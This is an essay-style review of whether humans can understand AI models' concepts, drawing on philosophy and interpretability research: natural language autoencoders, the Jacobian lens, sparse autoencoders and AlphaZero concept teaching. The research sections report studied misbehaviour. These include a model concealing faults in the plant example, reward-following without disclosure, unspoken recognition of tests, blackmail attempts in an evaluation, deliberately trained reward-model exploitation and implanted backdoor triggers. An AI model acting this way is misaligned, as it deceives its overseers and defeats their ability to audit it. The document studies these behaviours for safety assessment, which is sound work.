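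Davidson's second point applies to the chemical plant example. "Intent to conceal" seemed not to fit because the score rises on some sound code, but the model may wrongly represent that code as faulty. If so, "intent to conceal" might be the right interpretation after all, combined with a false belief. The researchers should check for that representation before they postulate a new concept.

Davidson's first point has less force here, because researchers have evidence besides speech. They can change a representation and watch what happens. A follower of Davidson may refuse to call the representation a concept until somebody interprets it, but the representation could still cause the model not to mention a fault.

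Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* in 1986. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk to one another and know many things, yet they could never understand general relativity. Nagel saw no reason why other beings could not have concepts that we could never understand, just as we have concepts that these people could not. The example shows that a mind with language can be unable to understand some concepts, but it does not show that ordinary adults have such limits.

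In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He reasons that a brain can carry out any computation, given enough time and external memory, so a machine's only possible advantages are speed and memory, which people can also increase. On this view, Nagel's higher beings could think faster than us but could not have thoughts that we could never understand.

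However, a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper and several lifetimes, the assessor could calculate every activation in the plant's model by hand and get the right score, but she still would not know what the score means. Deutsch would reply that understanding comes from creating explanations, which people can do without limit. That may be true, but the argument from computation doesn't establish it. His claim also applies only to things that have explanations, and some of the distinctions a model uses may have no explanation much simpler than the model itself.

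Nagel's earlier essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) argues that a person could know all about a bat's sonar and still not know how the world seems to the bat. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that a model could similarly draw distinctions along dimensions that people don't have. But Nagel was writing about experience. Zoologists can predict where a bat will fly without sharing its experience, and prediction is much closer to what an assessor needs.

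Colin McGinn's idea of cognitive closure, from his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, is closer to the assessor's problem. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys will never grasp what an electron is, and McGinn thought humans probably have blind spots too, since they are also animals. Deutsch replies that humans crossed a threshold that monkeys did not. Neither has a test to distinguish an incomprehensible concept from one that nobody has understood yet.

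An assessor with a deadline may not need to know whether a model's concepts are impossible for her to learn or only slow to learn, because a concept that would take her ten years is as useless for next month's decision as one she could never learn. Length alone can cause the same problem. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code, and reading that much at 1,000 lines a day, 250 days a year, would take her at least 120 years.

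The difference matters when she decides what to recommend. If people could learn the concept, delaying deployment and paying for research or training might solve the problem. Otherwise, waiting would achieve nothing, and she would have to base her decision on something else. The fact that a concept is expressible in principle is therefore a reason to keep looking for an interpretation, but not a substitute for one in a safety case.

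### Image features that people cannot see

A 2019 study of image classifiers gives a real example of a useful representation that people could not interpret. Researchers already knew that changing a picture too slightly for anyone to notice could make a classifier mislabel it, for instance calling a panda a gibbon. Most regarded these "adversarial examples" as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifiers were responding to real patterns in the data.

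They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. In the simplest case a picture has one of two labels, y = +1 or y = −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

E stands for the average over all pictures. The feature is robust if it still agrees when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

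A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict an image's label until someone tampers with the image. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish non-robust features from robust ones, because any feature that predicts the label improves the classifier's accuracy. The classifier can therefore rely on a faint pattern across thousands of pixels as readily as on ears and tails.

To show that such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label for each picture in a set and altered its pixels slightly until a standard classifier assigned that label. The classifier might now label a picture of a dog as a cat, although people would still see a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with their wrong labels, and it did well at labelling unaltered pictures correctly. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, the features people could see were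 almost no help in predicting them, so the new classifier must have learned from patterns invisible to people.

Researchers could locate, use and manipulate these features without knowing what they were, as Pierucci and colleagues describe. It is less clear that the features are concepts humans cannot understand. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)* argues that some are small patterns entangled with features people do recognise, which would make them easier to interpret than they look. Others may be accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans.

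*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports an experiment in which people guessed a computer's labels for nonsense images with above-chance accuracy. The images were visibly strange, so we can infer little from the result about image changes too small to notice.

Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, so past observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well. W. V. Quine argued that people expect the next emerald to be green because evolution made them notice the similarities that had proved reliable. His explanation justifies trusting familiar concepts without showing that unfamiliar ones are unreliable.

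The assessor at the chemical plant faces Goodman's problem when she asks whether the score will still predict omissions when the plant starts making a new chemical. If the score tracked something she recognised, she could use whatever else she knows about that thing to help her answer.

Buckner asks whether non-robust features are real patterns in the world or artifacts of the network, as lens flare is an artifact of the camera. A scientist would want to remove the artifacts, but an assessor has to worry about both kinds of feature because either can change what a model does.

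### AlphaGo's move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and people still cite it as an example of knowledge only a machine had. Kim used the match in a 2022 keynote, according to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). Hewitt and colleagues place the idea behind the move in M − H, the concepts that machines have and humans lack, and say that nobody has understood that idea yet.

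The move is weaker evidence of a conceptual gap than its fame suggests. Strong players would not have chosen it, but they might still be able to understand it. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible continuations, so it might have found the move by calculating further with familiar ideas. The move alone cannot show whether AlphaGo used a new concept, so researchers would have to find an internal representation that produced the move and show that it also affected play in other positions.

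Go players have since learned a lot from programs. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, wrote that programs had changed how people judge corner variations. But the players learned this from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs. If move 37 reflects a new concept at all, people may be able to learn it from examples, which would put it in the second grade.

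### Olah's curve

Hubinger's post describes Olah's conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more capable. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer and more like human ones. Olah expected this to continue until about human level, after which the concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien.

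Olah called the post a "pretty accurate description" of his views. When a commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, would fall on the curve, he said he could only speculate. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped people could understand them with effort. He expected the concepts on the downward slope to be very useful to anyone who masters them, but to take more and more work to master. So his curve can fall without reaching concepts that nobody can learn.

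The post offers little evidence. It gives no measurements for the falling part, and for the rising part it mentions only that the image classifier InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker classifier. Filan doubted even this comparison, because researchers did not know how the networks constructed their apparently human concepts. He added that a concept may be simple but still hard to identify from the mechanism that implements it. For example, people easily understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists cannot identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

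A model can be far ahead of people in one field and behind them in another, so "human level" is not a single point, and the curve might turn down in mathematics long before it does in plumbing. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen because a machine that does what people can't must understand things they don't. But superhuman performance may come from computing power alone, as it did with the early chess engines, in which case a better model need not have stranger concepts.

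Training could also widen the gap between human and model concepts without any rise in capability. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which models that had learned human language drifted away from it once their training rewarded only success at a shared task. They suggest that models trained together might develop shared internal concepts that help them cooperate and have no human equivalent. This is still a hypothesis, because the experiments showed drift in the models' messages rather than in their concepts.

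Hubinger thought the final fall in Olah's curve might come from assuming that the human overseer works unaided. An "amplified" overseer, a person assisted by AI, might find models ever easier to interpret, or at least no harder. That would help whoever worked with the assistant, but the plant's manager and the people living nearby would still need the assistant's findings explained in concepts they have.

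## How much of present models can be put into human words

Researchers have measured how much of a model's internal activity they can describe, break into parts or trace, but nobody has directly measured the gap between a model's concepts and people's. Every method leaves some of the activity unaccounted for. This remainder may include concepts that people lack, but noise in the model and weaknesses in the tools would also leave a remainder. A tool can also capture part of a model's activity without anyone understanding that part.

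### Turning activations into text and back

At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe the activations of another. This model, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer at one point in a text and writes a description of a few hundred words. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. If it comes close, the description must have contained most of the information. The researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder, and they train it in three steps:

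1. They start with two copies of the model under study. At this point the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received activations from a middle layer as input.
2. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They pair each answer with the activations of the model under study at that point, and train the verbalizer to produce the answer from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
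3. They continue with new activations and no answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning strengthens the descriptions that let the reconstructor come closest, while the reconstructor learns from its errors. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting into unreadable text.

Write h for the original activations, ĥ for the rebuilt ones and h̄ for the average over many texts. The share recovered is

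1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences. The share is 0 if the descriptions are no more use than guessing the average every time, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the final versions.

The share was still rising slowly when the researchers stopped training, so some of the missing 20% to 40% reflects when they stopped rather than what words cannot express. The length limit on the descriptions probably accounts for some of it too.

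The recovered share also differs from the share that people can understand. In early experiments without the second step, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, because the two models were using a code that people could not read. To check the final versions for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

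Removing contradictions from the descriptions did much more damage. The researchers expected this because the edit discards information, but a human reader would probably discard the contradictions too.

A description could recover most of the activations and still omit the part an assessor needs. The score at the chemical plant is a single direction. If a layer has 5,000 activations that vary equally in all directions, the score accounts for 0.02% of the variation, so losing it would hardly affect the share recovered. The plant's researchers could check whether it was lost by calculating the score from the rebuilt activations and comparing it with the original. If the two matched, the information would be somewhere in the descriptions, and the researchers could look for the words that conveyed it.

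### What the descriptions get wrong, and what they find

The descriptions contain made-up claims. When a text discusses a dynasty, the description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable about themes than about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

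These checks cover only claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims that the model suspects or plans something cannot be checked this way, so the researchers looked for other evidence in each case.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, a possible cue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the question was in English but the answer was still in the original language.

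In another case, the researchers edited a description. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the word matched something the model was using, although the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version.

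The audit also looked for signs that the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one description that referred to testing. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations about designing evaluations. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, however, its output mentioned testing more often than the descriptions did. Researchers can use these rates to compare evaluations, but the rates do not show how often the model takes a situation to be a test.

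All these findings involve familiar concepts, such as Russian, reward and test. They show that people can describe some important internal states of a current model. They provide little evidence about whether it also has unfamiliar concepts, because the verbalizer always answers in words. Given a concept with no name, it would presumably produce the closest words it had, and a reader might not notice anything unusual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with a deliberately implanted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

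### What a model is poised to say

Another Anthropic team asked which of a model's representations the model itself is ready to put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activations would affect what the model says, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate this effect on the final layer and average it over 1,000 texts:

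J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h stands for the activations at the layer under study, h_final for those at the last layer, and J for a grid of numbers. The averaging picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, as opposed to its effect in one particular text. The model already has a last step, W, that turns final activations into a score for each token, meaning a word or fragment of a word. Apart from a rescaling, the lens applies the same step to Jh:

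token scores = W J h

The highest-scoring tokens roughly list what the model is ready to put into words. For example, when the researchers gave a model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

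The J-space is the researchers' name for the activity that a small number of these directions can express. About 25 are typically active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in activations, after allowing for what random directions would explain.

The figure measures what the model is poised to say, and people can describe plenty of things that the model isn't poised to say, so the other 90% isn't necessarily beyond human words. For instance, while a model writes text with lines of even length, it tracks the number of characters in the line. The number stays out of the J-space unless somebody asks about it, but people can still describe it in words, such as "forty-six characters".

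Much of the rest seems to do routine work. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each point in a text, across many layers. The model could still classify the sentiment of a review and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at two-step reasoning.

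Even familiar concepts lie mostly outside the J-space. The researchers recorded the activations that distinguish one concept from a hundred others, and typically found only 6% to 7% of the variation inside the J-space. That small part still had much more effect on what the model said. Swapping it for another concept's moved the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger part outside. A safety case that reported only the percentage of variation explained could therefore badly misjudge how much its authors had understood.

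An assessor would want to know whether dangerous reasoning passes through the J-space. In the blackmail test, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the scenario. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens shows all such reasoning. They warn that a model might come to misbehave so automatically that the behaviour bypassed the J-space, much as its use of Spanish did.

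### Objections to the J-space findings

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues had compared the J-space to the brain's "global workspace", which, in one theory of consciousness, makes a small part of the brain's information available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, welcomed the comparison but pointed out that the brain's workspace depends on loops of activity that a language model largely lacks.

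They also thought that 25 active directions probably represented far fewer ideas, since several words can describe one thing. Further experiments supported this view. When a model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any time.

Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accepted that some representations are especially available for reasoning and report, but were not convinced that these form a single system. Several separate mechanisms might make them available. If so, an assessor who confirmed that the lens worked for arithmetic would have less reason to trust it for deception. Butlin and colleagues also objected that the lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token. A model may have separate representations for a sheepdog, a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it, and the lens could miss all three.

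Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models store intermediate results in something like the J-space. But he expects the lens to miss important concepts and raise many false alarms, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. He also doubts part of the blackmail result. He thinks suppressing "test" and similar words may only stop the model from writing that it is being tested, and that this omission may then change how it reasons.

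Nanda's team repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available Chinese model. Several worked, at least weakly, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because his team made mistakes or the model was less capable.

They also found that when Qwen read ambiguous sentences, Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean" appeared, some of the whole phrases that its vocabulary includes as single tokens. The original researchers could not have seen this. Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the researchers pushed its activations away from those phrases, it might praise the nutritional value of eggs instead. Nanda calls the result preliminary, and his team chose the examples by hand.

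He suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent the same thing, but that the lens cannot show it because it takes several tokens to say in English. A researcher who used only an English vocabulary might have missed this representation or mistaken it for an alien concept, even though English speakers can describe it in four words.

At some points in a text, the words with the highest scores make no sense to readers. Gurnee and colleagues have not studied these cases systematically, and do not know whether they are noise, concepts with no one-token name, or something meaningful that the researchers failed to recognise. A count of these cases would be more relevant to the conceptual gap than the 10% figure, particularly if it also covered how many still made no sense with a larger vocabulary.

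### What sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing leave out

Sparse autoencoders do not begin with words. They learn a large collection of directions, called features, and approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is active, and ε is what the sum does not capture. People try to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

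In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their sparse autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in a layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which leaves up to 35% in the error term, ε. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured what their autoencoder missed by its effect on the model's performance. When they replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Both models are now several generations old.

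Researchers sometimes call ε "dark matter". In 2024, Engels and colleagues predicted about half of it from the original activations with a linear formula. This suggests that much of ε is systematic structure that sparse autoencoders fail to capture, but it does not show whether people could understand that structure.

A recent experiment shows how a tool can miss a concept that people have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One of these errors was a preference for chocolate in recipes. AI agents investigated why the model behaved oddly. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text helped the agents find separate oddities, such as the preference for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents with a natural language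 autoencoder often found descriptions such as "known reward model biases".

The connecting idea was easy to express in English. The sparse autoencoder probably missed it because the idea was rare in its training text. The natural language autoencoder could miss it too, since a version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow a model's computation from one feature to the next, up to its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

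The other three-quarters did not necessarily involve concepts people lack. Circuit tracing inherits the errors of the features it uses, and the 2025 version did not explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. The researchers also relied on their own judgement of what was "satisfying", and they hadn't chosen the prompts at random. The figure is still discouraging for a safety case, because an assessor who needs an account of one particular decision cannot count on getting it.

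### Reasons to expect shared concepts

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed a reason why models and people might share many concepts even if nobody designed them to. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a physical system have no effect far away. Let X be the full state of a tank at the chemical plant, down to every molecule, and Y what happens elsewhere in the plant. A summary f(X), such as the tank's temperature, pressure and contents, may tell an engineer nearly everything about Y that X could:

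P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

A person or a neural network learning to predict the plant's behavior would benefit from representing pressure. Wentworth's hypothesis is that compact summaries like pressure exist for most physical systems, that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different learners find roughly the same ones. If all three claims hold, most of what a model represents about the physical world should be familiar to people or at least learnable.

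The hypothesis is most plausible for things like tanks and trees, which people and models both have to predict. It is less reassuring about concepts that are useful only for a model's own tasks. A language model may benefit from making fine distinctions between kinds of grader or website styles, which few people have ever needed to do. Classifiers also use image patterns that people cannot see, which is another difficulty for the hypothesis.

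*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) presented evidence that models become more alike as they improve. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, found the captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The researchers suggested that both were converging on a shared statistical model of reality. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the agreement was weak or was strong but obscured by noise.

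Gröger, Wen and Brbić later showed that some measures of similarity rise just because networks get larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs many times to see what score chance would produce. After the correction, similarity in the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but items that were close neighbours in one model were still close neighbours in others. For example, two models might both place a spaniel next to a terrier but arrange dogs, furniture and weather differently.

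Even complete agreement among models would not mean that people could understand them, since no human took part in these comparisons. Besides representing the same world, models have similar training data, designs and goals. They can also share patterns that people lack, as the two image classifiers in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues did.

Convergence could still save work, because people who learned an unfamiliar concept from one model could look for it in others instead of starting again. Local agreement might be enough to find a matching representation, but researchers would have to test whether that representation covered the same cases.

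### Why finding familiar concepts proves little

Interpretability methods favour concepts familiar to people, as Pierucci and colleagues pointed out, so the many familiar concepts researchers have found in language models don't show that the gap is small. The Jacobian lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary. The natural language autoencoder begins by imitating Claude's guesses, in English, about what a model is thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their instructions to Claude deliberately steer its answers. To measure whether the autoencoder's descriptions improved, they tested for information they already expected to find, such as a user's occupation.

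The physicist Arthur Eddington described the same mistake in 1939. A man studies sea life with a net whose holes are two inches wide, and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

A simple calculation shows how little such a catch proves. Evidence changes the odds of a claim in proportion to how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(familiar concepts found | small gap) / P(familiar concepts found | large gap)

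Suppose a method has a 99% chance of finding many familiar concepts in a model if the gap between the model's concepts and human ones is small, and a 95% chance if the gap is large. If the method finds many, someone who thought the two equally likely would move from 50% to 51% in favour of a small gap.

The findings are more informative when researchers test whether the named concepts cause the model's answers. In 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the J-space part of the model's representation of the unspoken middle step, and the answer changed as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation worked 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. The answers to these questions therefore depended very little on anything the lens had missed. But they had chosen questions whose middle step had a name, such as "spider" or "China", so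 the result may not hold for tasks that people solve differently from the model or cannot solve at all.

A harder test would use tasks at which models outperform people. Researchers could replace a model's activations with versions rebuilt from human-readable descriptions and measure how much of its advantage over people remained. If nearly all of it remained, the descriptions would contain the information that advantage depends on, although people might still struggle to use them.

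If the advantage disappeared, the researchers would have to find out why. They could scramble the remainder at random to see whether the model used it. If scrambling made no difference, the remainder would be noise for that task. They could also try longer descriptions and more training to see whether the tool caused the loss. If some of the remainder still mattered and no improvement to the tool captured it, they would have a candidate for a concept that people lack, and could try to teach it to somebody.

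## Teaching people the concepts a model has learned

The most direct way to find out whether people can learn a model's concept is to try to teach it to them. Researchers at Oxford and Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2023) describes a search for concepts that even the best players lacked.

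### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. From any position, the search selects one line of play over many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept often explains the choice. For example, AlphaZero might choose a line because it makes the pieces more active. If a direction v tracks this concept, positions along the chosen line should score higher on v than positions along the inferior ones.

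Write h⁺_t for the activations t moves into the preferred line, h⁻_t for those t moves into an inferior line, and v · h for the weighted sum that gives the score. The researchers look for the v that makes

|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

as small as possible, while meeting the condition

v · h⁺_t ≥ v · h⁻_t for every t

(A v of all zeros would meet the condition trivially, so it does not count.) Keeping the first sum small forces most of the numbers in v to zero, which removes irrelevant information. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves, so that fewer directions fit by accident. No step requires human labels, which removes one reason interpretability methods keep finding familiar concepts.

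The researchers applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They expected these positions to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network, the student, could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples raised it to a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of self-play training.

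This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates because it required that the student not already know the concept. The figure therefore does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody can learn.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and extracted the main directions along which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept from the two sets of directions:

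novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this number was positive no matter how many directions they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

The novelty score compares games rather than players' knowledge. A grandmaster may know a concept that rarely appears in human games, perhaps because using it safely takes too much calculation under time pressure. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that people lack the concept.

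### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four new ones afterwards. For each puzzle, they had to find the best continuation, and an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's. For the teaching, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the first set of puzzles. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

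| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal article prints the last result as 7 of 15, but its stated gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% that Schut and colleagues gave in the preprint.)

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply one of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

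In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first put it on a different square, where Black could drive it back with a pawn move, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour draws out the pawn move, which weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

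The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of the four afterwards. But nobody can say exactly what the concept is. The researchers' rough description includes exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, and they warn that it may not capture the concept fully. They also concede that it may not be clear what their two published examples have in common.

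Hewitt and colleagues cite this study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable". Schut and colleagues claim less, calling their results a proof of concept. They describe no comparison group of players, so grandmasters who had studied other positions from AlphaZero's games might have improved just as much. There is some reason to suspect this, because training the student network on the positions for one concept also improved its moves in random positions.

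The players may also have learned only to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who constantly look for unusual ideas. A better test would include positions that resemble the examples but where the obvious move is best. Someone who had only learned to distrust obvious moves would get those wrong.

### Telling male eyes from female eyes

Doctors have learned from a neural network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which they could not do before. Networks could already do this, and *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used one to find the differences that doctors had missed.

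They first trained the network on a few thousand photographs of healthy eyes. They scored it by how often it rated a random man's eye as more likely to be male than a random woman's, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance would score 1. It scored 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of new photographs.

Next, the researchers used interpretability tools to highlight the areas that influenced the network most, and to alter photographs so that the network would classify them more strongly as male or female. In the "male" versions, thick tubes resembling blood vessels appeared, and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, became more prominent. The researchers used these pictures only as a source of ideas, from which they listed 14 specific differences to look for. They found nine in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up in another 400. In male eyes, the network of blood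 vessels was longer, with more branches and branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter on the side nearer the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people who had never worked with such images. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the male eye in each. Both groups got 52% right, no better than guessing. Everyone then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. The ophthalmologists got 74% right during practice. In a second test without feedback, they also scored far higher than before the training, by 2.63 standard deviations.

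The network's score also measures how well it picks the male eye from a pair. So during practice, the doctors did about as well as the network that inspired the lesson, though perhaps not on the same photographs.

Unlike the chess researchers, Delavari and colleagues could put what they taught into words, which is probably why the training was so quick. But the doctors may not have learned the network's concept. The photographs in the last two stages confirmed only that male and female eyes differ in these ways, and the network may also rely on something else. Other networks score much higher, up to 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* describes the features behind that performance as still "elusive".

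A doctor can use features that work even if the network relies on different ones. But a safety case makes claims about the network, so it matters a great deal there whether the network uses the same features.

### New words for machine concepts

Once people have learned an unfamiliar concept, they need a way to talk about it. Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed by playing and discussing games. Without these words, conversations about tactics would be much longer. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose coining new words for machine concepts that people need to learn, and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

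A good new word must be neither too precise nor too vague. A word for the exact position of every chair around one table would almost never be useful, and a word as general as "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues see the same problem in interpretability, where a complete record of a model's arithmetic is too detailed for people to understand, while tests of its behaviour give too little information about how it will behave in future.

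A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers add a token for a new word and train only that token's embedding. They train it on preference data, which records which answers to favour over others, until putting the new word in a prompt leads the model to give answers of the favoured kind. People can then use the word in ordinary sentences and combine it with other words.

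Hewitt and colleagues created three such words. Users could control the length of the model's answers with "length_H" and get more varied answers with "diverse_H". The H stands for "human", because both words teach the model a human concept. Only the third word, "good_M", can teach people a concept the model has, which is what an assessor needs. It stands for the model's own standard of a good answer in some field, and people can study the answers it produces to learn what that standard is.

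The first two words show that a model can learn a new word well enough to act on it. But people already know what "long" and "varied" mean, so these examples don't show that people can learn a word for a concept they lack. Even "good_M" starts from a familiar idea, and the question is how far the model's version departs from it.

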